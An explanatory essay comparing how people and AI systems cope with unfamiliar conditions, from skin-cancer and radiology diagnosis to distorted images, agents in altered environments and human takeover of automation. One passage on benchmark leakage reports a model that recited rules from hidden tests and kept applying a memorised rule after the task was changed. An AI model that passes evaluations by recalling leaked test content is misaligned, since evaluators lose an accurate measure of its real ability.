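A 2019 competition included people as well as algorithms. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers gave 64 teams 25,331 magnified photographs of skin in eight diagnostic categories, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The 8,238 test images also contained conditions outside those categories, such as eczema, psoriasis and scars. An algorithm was supposed to put these in a ninth category, "not trained". Eighteen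 dermatologists practised on 90 of the training images and then classified a sample of the test images.

| Correctly classified | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Ordinary moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Conditions absent from training | 26% | 6% | 1% |

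The best algorithms did worst on the untrained conditions. A typical network divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so designers have to add a way for it to choose none of them. Some teams treated an even spread of confidence as a sign that the picture was unfamiliar, but this fails when the network is confident and wrong. The most common wrong answer was basal cell carcinoma, which is often pink, as are eczema and scars. The winning team collected its own pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin to train a "not trained" category, yet its algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the untrained images.

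The scoring may have contributed. The organisers ranked algorithms by their average accuracy over the nine categories, so a team that gave up on the ninth category lost at most a ninth of the possible score. But the top 25 algorithms labelled 47% of the untrained images as cancer, and most of these images showed harmless conditions, so relying on the algorithms in a clinic would have led to many needless biopsies.

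These conditions were new to the algorithms but not to the dermatologists, who see eczema and scars all the time and still put only 26% of the images in the right category. The result is therefore weaker evidence of human adaptability than it first appears, but it is good evidence that the algorithms were poor at detecting conditions outside their training.

Even with conditions it had not been trained on included, the best algorithm classified about 19 of every 30 images correctly, compared with about 16 for the dermatologists. About five images in each set of 30 showed these untrained conditions. Based on these figures, the dermatologists would have been more accurate overall only if such images had made up roughly 40% of the total. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and patients would not.

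The competition also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an unfamiliar hospital from the effect of harder cases. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on images from Barcelona. The Barcelona images were closer to everyday practice and more varied in quality. The algorithm had trained on images from both hospitals, so much of the difference must come from the images themselves.

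A larger comparison in 2026, led by Julien Anriot and Luc Thomas in Lyon, included newer systems. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* compared three systems with 652 physicians on cases that included rare and atypical tumours. A network of the kind used in 2019 was right 56.7% of the time, less often than even physicians with less than a year's experience. PanDerm, a model with much broader training on skin images, was right 72.2% of the time. It matched physicians with three to ten years' experience and fell just short of the 74.2% scored by those with more than ten.

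Broad training has therefore overturned the finding that algorithms do worse than nearly every physician on realistic skin cases. It is less clear whether it has solved the problem of unfamiliar diseases, because the published summary doesn't give separate results for those absent from PanDerm's training. One result suggests that unfamiliar material can still reduce accuracy. When the researchers also gave PanDerm ordinary photographs and patient details, which usually help physicians, its accuracy fell to 66.3%. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that the researchers think the likely cause is a distribution shift, because PanDerm had trained on close-ups and these photographs were taken from further away.

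PanDerm was much better than the physicians at deciding whether a growth was cancerous. McNulty gives its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmless and on cancerous growths) as 82%, against 65% for the physicians. But its lead came mainly from correctly identifying harmless growths, and the most experienced physicians missed the fewest cancers.

### Altered exam questions and new information

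General-purpose models do very well on ordinary medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored 95.6% to 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national licensing exam. Because exam questions and answers are widely available online, researchers have looked for ways to tell whether a model works out the answer or recognises a familiar pattern.

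Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in a set of standard multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models tested did worse on these than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's score fell least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3's fell most, from 81% to 43%.

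Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine hadn't changed, but the altered questions set a different task. A candidate answering the original questions only has to find the best option, while the altered ones require being sure that every remaining option is wrong, which people usually find harder too. The researchers didn't test any physicians, so nobody knows how much of the drop is peculiar to machines. The two models designed to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops. Most leading models now work that way, so the 38-point fall is probably out of date, but confirming this would take a new test.

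Doctors also have to revise a judgement when they learn something new. Liam McCoy and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested this with 750 questions of a type medical schools call script concordance tests. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains the format. A question might describe a patient with chest pain and propose a blood clot in the lung. The test-taker then learns that one leg is swollen and rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

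There is no single correct answer. The usual method is to put the question to a panel of experts and give credit for agreeing with them:

credit = experts who chose this answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten experts say +1, three say +2 and one says 0, an answer of +1 earns a full point, +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth. Someone who always moves in the right direction but too far therefore loses a lot of credit.

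The models often did worse than senior trainee doctors, which AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. McCoy told ICT&health (*Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*) that models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when the facts changed. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did worse than the company's simpler GPT-4o. Extra reasoning seems to have helped models cope with Bedi's altered questions but not with this test.

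The script concordance test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about probabilities. In another experiment, 553 medical practitioners estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Their estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 and o1-preview, and on a heart-disease case o1-preview came much closer to the figures in the medical literature. A model could therefore lose points for giving a better answer than the expert panel's. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since human trainees were scored the same way.

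### Difficult scans

Radiologists beat AI models most clearly in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). The test has 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one definite diagnosis that a reader can make from the image alone. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

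The selection somewhat favoured radiologists, because two experienced radiologists chose the cases and kept only those of kinds both had seen in the previous five years. The cases were difficult, but few would have been completely new to a specialist. The researchers searched the web to check that the images weren't already public, so the models could not have memorised them. The test is therefore good evidence of how well a model could read an unseen scan in August 2025, but weaker evidence of how people cope with something they have never met.

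Later in 2025, the same laboratory reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%, above the 45% that the original paper gives for trainees, who had outscored every model in that study. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the paper also gives trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would average about 56%. Gemini 3 Pro was still far behind qualified radiologists, but several generations of models have appeared since.

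### Physicians and models on hard published cases

The strongest results for machines come from written cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes puzzling cases to teach doctors, and researchers have used them to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. Arjun Manrai of Harvard told Harvard Magazine that the cases are full of "arcane or distracting matter" (*AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*).

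In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 of these cases into something closer to a control task. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model has the full case and reveals only what each request would have uncovered. It invents a plausible result for any test the original doctors didn't do, because a missing result would suggest that the test was pointless. What the doctor or model learns therefore depends on what they request, although the patient's illness doesn't progress in the meantime.

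Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending and the last checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the harness, OpenAI's o3 model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

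At its most accurate, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. The 21 physicians it was compared with averaged 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%. But all 21 were generalists, who in practice would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft also barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source, saying they might have found the published cases. This rule took away tools that doctors use every day.

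Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues made a broader comparison in a project led from Harvard and Stanford. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026) reports their six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. In some tests, doctors could look things up in "conventional resources", which an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes as things like internet searches and UpToDate, a reference work for doctors.

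| Test | What physicians could use | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stepwise journal cases | No online sources | 19.9% | 85.5% (MAI-DxO) |
| Six unpublished cases | Conventional resources | 74% | 97% (o1-preview) |
| The same six cases | GPT-4 as well | 76% | 92% (GPT-4 alone) |
| Emergency patients on arrival | The patient's record | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% (o1) |
| The same patients on admission | The patient's record | 78.9% and 69.7% | 81.6% (o1) |

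Physicians who could look things up in conventional resources still scored lower than o1-preview, but with only six cases, the difference could just about be due to chance. More strikingly, physicians with GPT-4 did hardly better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Studies of radiologists have also found that doctors don't always make good use of a machine's advice, and endoscopists who got used to AI help during colonoscopy appear to have lost some of their own skill.

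In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician who blogs as allenlimd objects that five of the six experiments took the physicians' scores from earlier publications, which used different graders. This matters most for a test of how to treat patients, where o1-preview scored 89% and physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. A slightly more generous grader could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

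The emergency experiment avoids this problem. Two senior physicians and the model gave opinions on the same 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital, and two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. When the patients arrived, the model was right or very close for 51 of them and the physicians for 42 and 38. By the time the patients were admitted, the model's total was 62 and the physicians' were 60 and 53, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Randomly selected patients mostly have ordinary illnesses, so this is better evidence about making a diagnosis from very little information than about coping with unfamiliar conditions.

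Two other systems have done well on the journal's cases. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Google's AMIE beat unassisted physicians on more than 300 of them, even though the physicians had test results that AMIE did not. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* describes Dr. CaBot, a Harvard-led system whose diagnoses internists judged more accurate and better reasoned than those of other doctors.

### Rare diseases and tidy cases

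Having already read the cases probably doesn't explain the models' wins. On 143 journal cases, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list 79.8% of the time for cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% for later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Microsoft kept its 56 newest cases hidden from the developers, and most of them were published after the models were trained. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest.

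A new case can still involve a disease that the model knows well. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a family doctor with 2,000 patients has a 2% chance of having a patient with it at any given time, and may never see a case in a whole career. A model may have read hundreds of reports about the same disease, so a rare disease can be new to the doctor without being new to the model.

Differences in relevant experience explain much of the apparent conflict. In the skin competition, the algorithms met conditions that were missing from their training but that dermatologists knew from daily practice. In the radiology comparison, specialists had recently seen similar cases, while the general-purpose models had learned far more from text than from scans. The journal cases favoured models because they involve diseases that appear more often in the medical literature than in any one doctor's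 surgery. The side with more relevant experience did better in all three comparisons, so none of them shows whether people or machines cope better with something new to both.

Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's work, because somebody has already talked to the patient, noticed what was odd and decided what to write down. In Microsoft's test, the answer to a direct question was always accurate, whereas a real patient might deny drinking hand sanitiser. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse with messier information than with cases tidied up by clinicians. They also point out that they tested only text, while a doctor can see how distressed a patient is.

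The emergency experiment partly addressed this objection, because the researchers used the records as they were. "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," one of them, Adam Rodman, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). But the nurses and doctors who wrote those records had chosen what to include.

In another 2026 study, Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard tested models on cases that unfolded in stages. A researcher quoted by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says models are great at naming a final diagnosis but "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". This can be true even though the model in Brodeur's study had its largest lead when it knew least. Rao's team scored models against the right answers, while Brodeur's compared them with physicians, who also struggle at the start.

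Rao's overall scores, which ranged from 64% to 78%, probably understate the models' accuracy. According to HealthDay (2026), each score is the area of a pentagon whose corners show the model's accuracy in five parts of the work, such as choosing tests. Area grows with the square of length, so a model that was 88% accurate in every part would score about 77%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the highest score, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

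The journal cases also include only patients whose illnesses were notable enough to publish, so a system that always suspects a rare disease would do well on them but badly in a clinic. Suppose one patient in 1,000 with a certain symptom has a rare disease, and the system finds it every time but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. Microsoft's researchers say they couldn't measure the rate of false alarms because none of their patients was healthy or had a minor complaint. The model o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

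A disease that was new to everyone would be a fairer test of coping with the unfamiliar. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed several patients with pneumonia they couldn't explain. They recognised the problem because the cases came close together and the usual tests found no cause, a pattern that no single case report would have shown. Researchers could mix the records of those first patients with records of ordinary pneumonia, give them to a model whose training ended before the outbreak, and see whether it reported something new or diagnosed the most similar disease in its training data. They would also need to give the same records to doctors, but all doctors now know about COVID-19.

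## Whether the human advantage shrinks as models improve

Most models in the medical comparisons already have successors, which would probably score higher on the same cases. A newer model can do better in unfamiliar conditions either because its score falls less when conditions change, or because it starts from a higher score and falls by as much as the old one.

### Separating robustness from general skill

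Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They plot the accuracy of many ordinary models under a distribution shift against the same models' accuracy in familiar conditions, and fit a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy the line predicts

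In symbols, ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies in familiar and shifted conditions, and β is the fitted line.

The line is straight on the scale ln(a / (1 − a)), which Xu and colleagues also use for human scores. The part inside the logarithm is the odds of a right answer, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that a certain shift halves the odds for ordinary models. The line is then

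ln(odds under the shift) = ln(odds in familiar conditions) − 0.69

| | Familiar accuracy | Predicted under the shift | Actual under the shift | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | 5 | +8.3 |
| Model B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | 14 | −5.8 |
| Model C | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 0 |

The accuracies of A and B come from Taori and colleagues, while the line and model C are invented for illustration. Model C has the smallest drop of the three, but it is exactly as robust as its score on familiar data predicts. Its drop is small because halving very high odds of a correct answer lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points.

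A person who scored 90% in both conditions would have an effective robustness of about +8. An ordinary machine would match that person in the unfamiliar condition once its accuracy in the familiar one reached about 95%. Machines can therefore overtake people in an unfamiliar condition just by getting better at the familiar task, without any gain in effective robustness.

This is largely what Taori and colleagues found. They tested 204 models that had learned to name objects from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For one comparison, they used a second test set that researchers had collected later by nearly the same method. People do about equally well on both test sets, but every ordinary model did worse on the second, and its score on the first predicted almost exactly how much worse. Years of improved designs had raised scores on both sets, but had not made models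 do better on the second than their scores on the first predicted.

The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even they gained little. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above the line. Of two models trained on the same 300 million pictures, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below it.

High effective robustness can also be misleading. In a test with video frames, some models trained to resist deliberate attacks were 6.7 points above the line on average. But this training had lowered their accuracy under familiar conditions so much that they typically did worse on the difficult frames than similar models that hadn't had it.

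*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) offers an explanation for the line. Better models tend to correctly classify nearly every picture that worse models do, plus some harder ones. If so, a shift that makes pictures harder leaves the models in the same order. But *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives examples of shifts that don't follow this pattern. The line also depends on what counts as familiar. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for models trained on ImageNet and models trained on another photo collection. A model can seem robust to a shift only because its training data resembled the shifted pictures.

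### Distorted pictures, 2018 to 2025

Object recognition has the longest series of tests on both people and machines. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on 12 kinds of altered picture. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people did better on every other alteration, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and one kind of noise. Under heavy noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

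The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion easily beat people on it but seldom improved on others. This was true even of two kinds of noise that look much the same to people, one that turns random pixels black or white and one that makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Training on many distortions at once hardly helped. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture still scored only 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

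Three years later, the gap had partly closed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some of the models' average scores were:

| Model | Training pictures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, larger training set | 14 million | 73.3% |
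| CLIP | 400 million, with text | 70.8% |
| ViT-L, smaller training set | about 1 million | 70.6% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% |

Noisy Student beat people by a large margin, the better-trained ViT-L also beat them, and CLIP came close. The amount of training data mattered more than anything else the researchers examined, although the model trained on the most pictures was not the best. The leading models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets, but people still led on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

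The people in this study again had only a fifth of a second per picture, so they might have done better with more time. It was also no longer clear which distortions were new to models trained on huge collections of pictures from the web, such as CLIP. The researchers thought CLIP had probably seen many grey or low-contrast pictures.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) confirmed this suspicion in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION, a vast set of web pictures used to train many models, and easily found blurred and noisy pictures like those in an older robustness test. They then designed six distortions that should be rare online. One, a mosaic, rebuilds the picture from small unrelated photographs. Another, a glitch, shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours. They tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models and 19 students, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

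| Distortion | EVA-G, best model overall | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitch | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Covered with shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Covered with small photographs | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
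| Average | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is a composite of different students, each the best of about six. The best model still beat this composite by 12 points on average.

EVA-G's lead came entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest setting, shapes or small photographs hide more than 90% of the object, and the researchers suspect that some models guess from what remains of the background. A patch of water suggests a boat, for instance, but that shortcut would fail for a boat in a garage. The best person beat EVA-G by 8 or 9 points on the mosaic and the glitch, where the viewer has to piece the picture together from misleading fragments.

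### Unusual poses and a brief glance

Rotation, unlike blur or noise, changes an object's whole outline. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made computer images of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with no background that could help identify them. People and models had to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

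| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Given time, people recognized rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision networks lost about a third of their score. The most robust of the five networks was trained on 3.6 billion pictures and still got only 70% of the rotated objects right. More training data had solved the problem of noisy images but not this one. Gemini was the exception, with Gemini 1.5 Pro close behind Flash at 96.6%. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's models are better at working out an unfamiliar view or saw more pictures of rotated objects in training.

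The choice of images made the networks look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use. Nearly half the rotated pictures were ones that a version of Noisy Student, the best model in the 2021 tests, had misnamed. In an earlier study it misnamed only 14.5% of random poses. Adjusting for this raises the five networks' average accuracy to roughly 76%, still far below people's.

When people saw an object for only 40 milliseconds, they were no more accurate than the networks, although they made different mistakes. People therefore seem to need a moment longer to process an object seen from an odd angle. With unlimited time, they took about two seconds to look and answer. A car on a motorway travels more than 50 metres in that time, so people's advantage in recognising objects from odd angles may come too late in some emergencies.

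These models are old now, but newer tests suggest that people still do better at some visual tasks. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can combine scattered details into a whole. On the same 60 items, people averaged 67% and none of three models exceeded 30%, though only seven people took part. The lead depends on the type of picture. The best model in the wider test beat people on one type, 88% to 71%, and lost on another, 18% to 89%.

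### Agents whose computers have changed

Recognising a picture takes one step, but an agent has to notice that a plan has failed and find another. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. A program called AGNI examined how GPT-5.5 had solved a task, identified a condition the solution relied on, and changed it. For example, if the solution saved a file in a certain folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only. The goal stayed the same, and the agent wasn't told about the change.

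Seven models attempted each task five times. The table gives their results on the largest of three sets, which has 140 pairs of original and altered tasks. The last column comes from fitting a line to the seven models' results, using Taori and colleagues' method.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | −6 |
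| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | −9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | +17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | −10 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | +3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | −3 |

The four best models on the original tasks all had smaller drops than the three worst, so better models generally lost less. But within each group, the order by size of drop differed from the order by original score. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 12 on the altered ones. The fitted line is rough because it is based on only seven models. AGNI also treated GPT-5.5 differently from the other models, targeting its habits but keeping only altered tasks that it could solve at least once.

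Singh and colleagues report no tests of people, so the study can't show whether a human programmer would have lost less. A programmer who finds a folder locked would usually unlock it or save the file elsewhere, but some of the other changes may be harder to spot.

Most of the difficulty lay in working out what had changed. When the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered 72% of their lost score on average. Recognising the change did not always lead a model to revise its plan. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 78% and Grok in only 47%. Weaker models more often repeated what had already failed. Extra reasoning cut GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 44 points to 33, much as extra viewing time helped people with rotated objects, but it did not reduce Kimi-2.6's.

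The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see what would narrow its gap:

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks, first method (GRPO) | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, second method (ECHO) | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| Half ordinary and half altered tasks (GRPO) | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |

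Singh and colleagues conclude that ordinary training raises scores without closing the gap. That is right in percentage points, but the second method, ECHO, looks better in relative terms. The released model kept about a fifth of its score when tasks changed, and nearly two-fifths after training with ECHO. Practice on altered tasks clearly helped the model with new tasks of the same kind, but on a harder set from another source, it raised the score on altered tasks only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

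### Better adaptation or a more familiar world

Models' progress in unfamiliar conditions may come from a better ability to adapt, or from training on so much that fewer conditions are unfamiliar to them. The rise from under 1% to human parity on ARC-AGI-3 fits either explanation, since developers had months to study the public games. Waymo's software fixes are closer to the second, because each covers a situation that its cars have already mishandled.

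Familiarity can produce gains as large as those seen in these tests. One model's average accuracy rose from 57% to 88% after training on 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions, a bigger gain than the best model's lead of about 20 points over the average person. But the best model had presumably never trained on most of these distortions, so its lead, apart from any help it got from the background, is some of the better evidence for real adaptation.

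Another problem is that models may already know the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that when 89 well-known programming tasks were slightly changed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi also stated rules that appeared only in hidden tests. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task mentioned none. An earlier audit found that the model kept applying such a rule even after someone had edited the task to contradict it.

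Leaked questions affected the scores of four other models to very different degrees. The paper recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, marking as wrong every question the model could recite. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last, while two of the others lost less than 2 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. It still shows that one model's lead can come from recall while another model's similar score mostly does not.

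The two explanations predict different results for the next condition that nobody has seen. If models adapt better, a new model should have a smaller drop than an old one even in a condition invented after both finished training. If the world has only become more familiar, the new model should do better in conditions that have since become common online, but lose as much as its predecessors in the latest one. With invented figures, the performance drops might look like this:

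| | Condition invented in 2024 | Condition invented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 30 points | 30 points |
| 2026 model that adapts better | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2026 model with broader training | 10 points | 30 points |

Only the last column distinguishes between the explanations. Most published comparisons resemble the middle column, because they run new models on old tests. For the last column, researchers would need to freeze several generations of models, invent a new condition, and test every generation on it before anyone could train a model on it. They would also need to check that the new condition was about as hard as the old one. Xu and colleagues' method of grading difficulty by human scores could help, and it would supply the human comparison that the terminal study lacks. Researchers would also have to account for starting scores, since a better model's drop in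 score can shrink without any gain in effective robustness.

Researchers could also test this more directly. With models whose training data is public, they could search for examples resembling the new condition and see whether performance drops more when such examples are rarer. They could also give people and models several attempts. A model that adapts should improve quickly from its mistakes, while one that relies on familiarity should improve little until its maker retrains it.

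For many purposes, training a system on more conditions may be nearly as good as making it better at adapting to unfamiliar ones. Suppose a system meets an unfamiliar condition on one trip in 1,000 and fails on half of those trips, which makes 50 failures in 100,000 trips. If training makes nine-tenths of those conditions familiar and the system then handles them correctly, 5 failures remain. Halving its failure rate on unfamiliar conditions instead would leave 25. But the system with broader training would still fail half the time when it met an unfamiliar condition.

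## People as the fallback when automation fails

However broadly developers train a machine, some conditions will be new to it, and many operators count on a person to take over when that happens. But most of the people who coped well in earlier comparisons were already in control. The players of ARC-AGI-3 had made every previous move themselves, and the crews in reactor simulators knew they were taking part in a test. A fallback driver or pilot may have only watched for the past hour, so their results don't show that people on standby adapt equally well.

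### Bainbridge's paradox

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is so hard for people to stand by and take over when automation fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, including the faults nobody planned for. But people learn to handle faults largely by running the system on ordinary days. Because the automation now does that for them, they don't get the practice they need to take over well.

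Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can move a temperature or a flow to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may go back to overshooting. Overshooting is especially harmful during a fault, because the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or clumsy control is making the readings swing.

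People also need time to learn what state a system is in. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on much less information about the system.

A successful takeover therefore has at least three steps: noticing the problem, working out what is happening, and carrying out the right response. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so someone who is good at every step can still be a mediocre fallback.

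In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, which partly hid the problem of relying on people when automation fails. Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. The most reliable systems might then need the most spending on training, because their operators would see the fewest faults.

### Noticing the problem

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The claim goes back to experiments in the 1940s by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed roughly a sixth of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. "Impossible" is too strong, since they still caught about three quarters of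 the jumps. But Mackworth's double jumps came every few minutes, whereas an autopilot may run for months without a serious fault.

Experienced professionals' attention drifts too. About every two minutes during a simulated flight, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 working Boeing 747 pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with no automatic guidance.

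Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by steering against the imbalance. The crew concentrated on the engine and didn't notice how close the autopilot was to its limit. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the growing pull much earlier. Bainbridge had described this danger two years before and recommended that automatic systems warn of unusual movements and fail obviously.

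Alarms help, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even a person who is looking at a hazard may not act. In a test-track study that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle, and 21 of the drivers hit it although they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

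### Taking back control of a car

A conditionally automated car drives itself on certain roads and lets the driver look away, but requests a takeover when it reaches its limits. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of takeovers, mostly in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers with a phone in their hands were slower. Those who had already done a takeover in the same experiment were faster, so a driver's first takeover on a real road may be slower than average.

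Regaining control takes longer than responding. In a simulator, Natasha Merat's group at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a takeover. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

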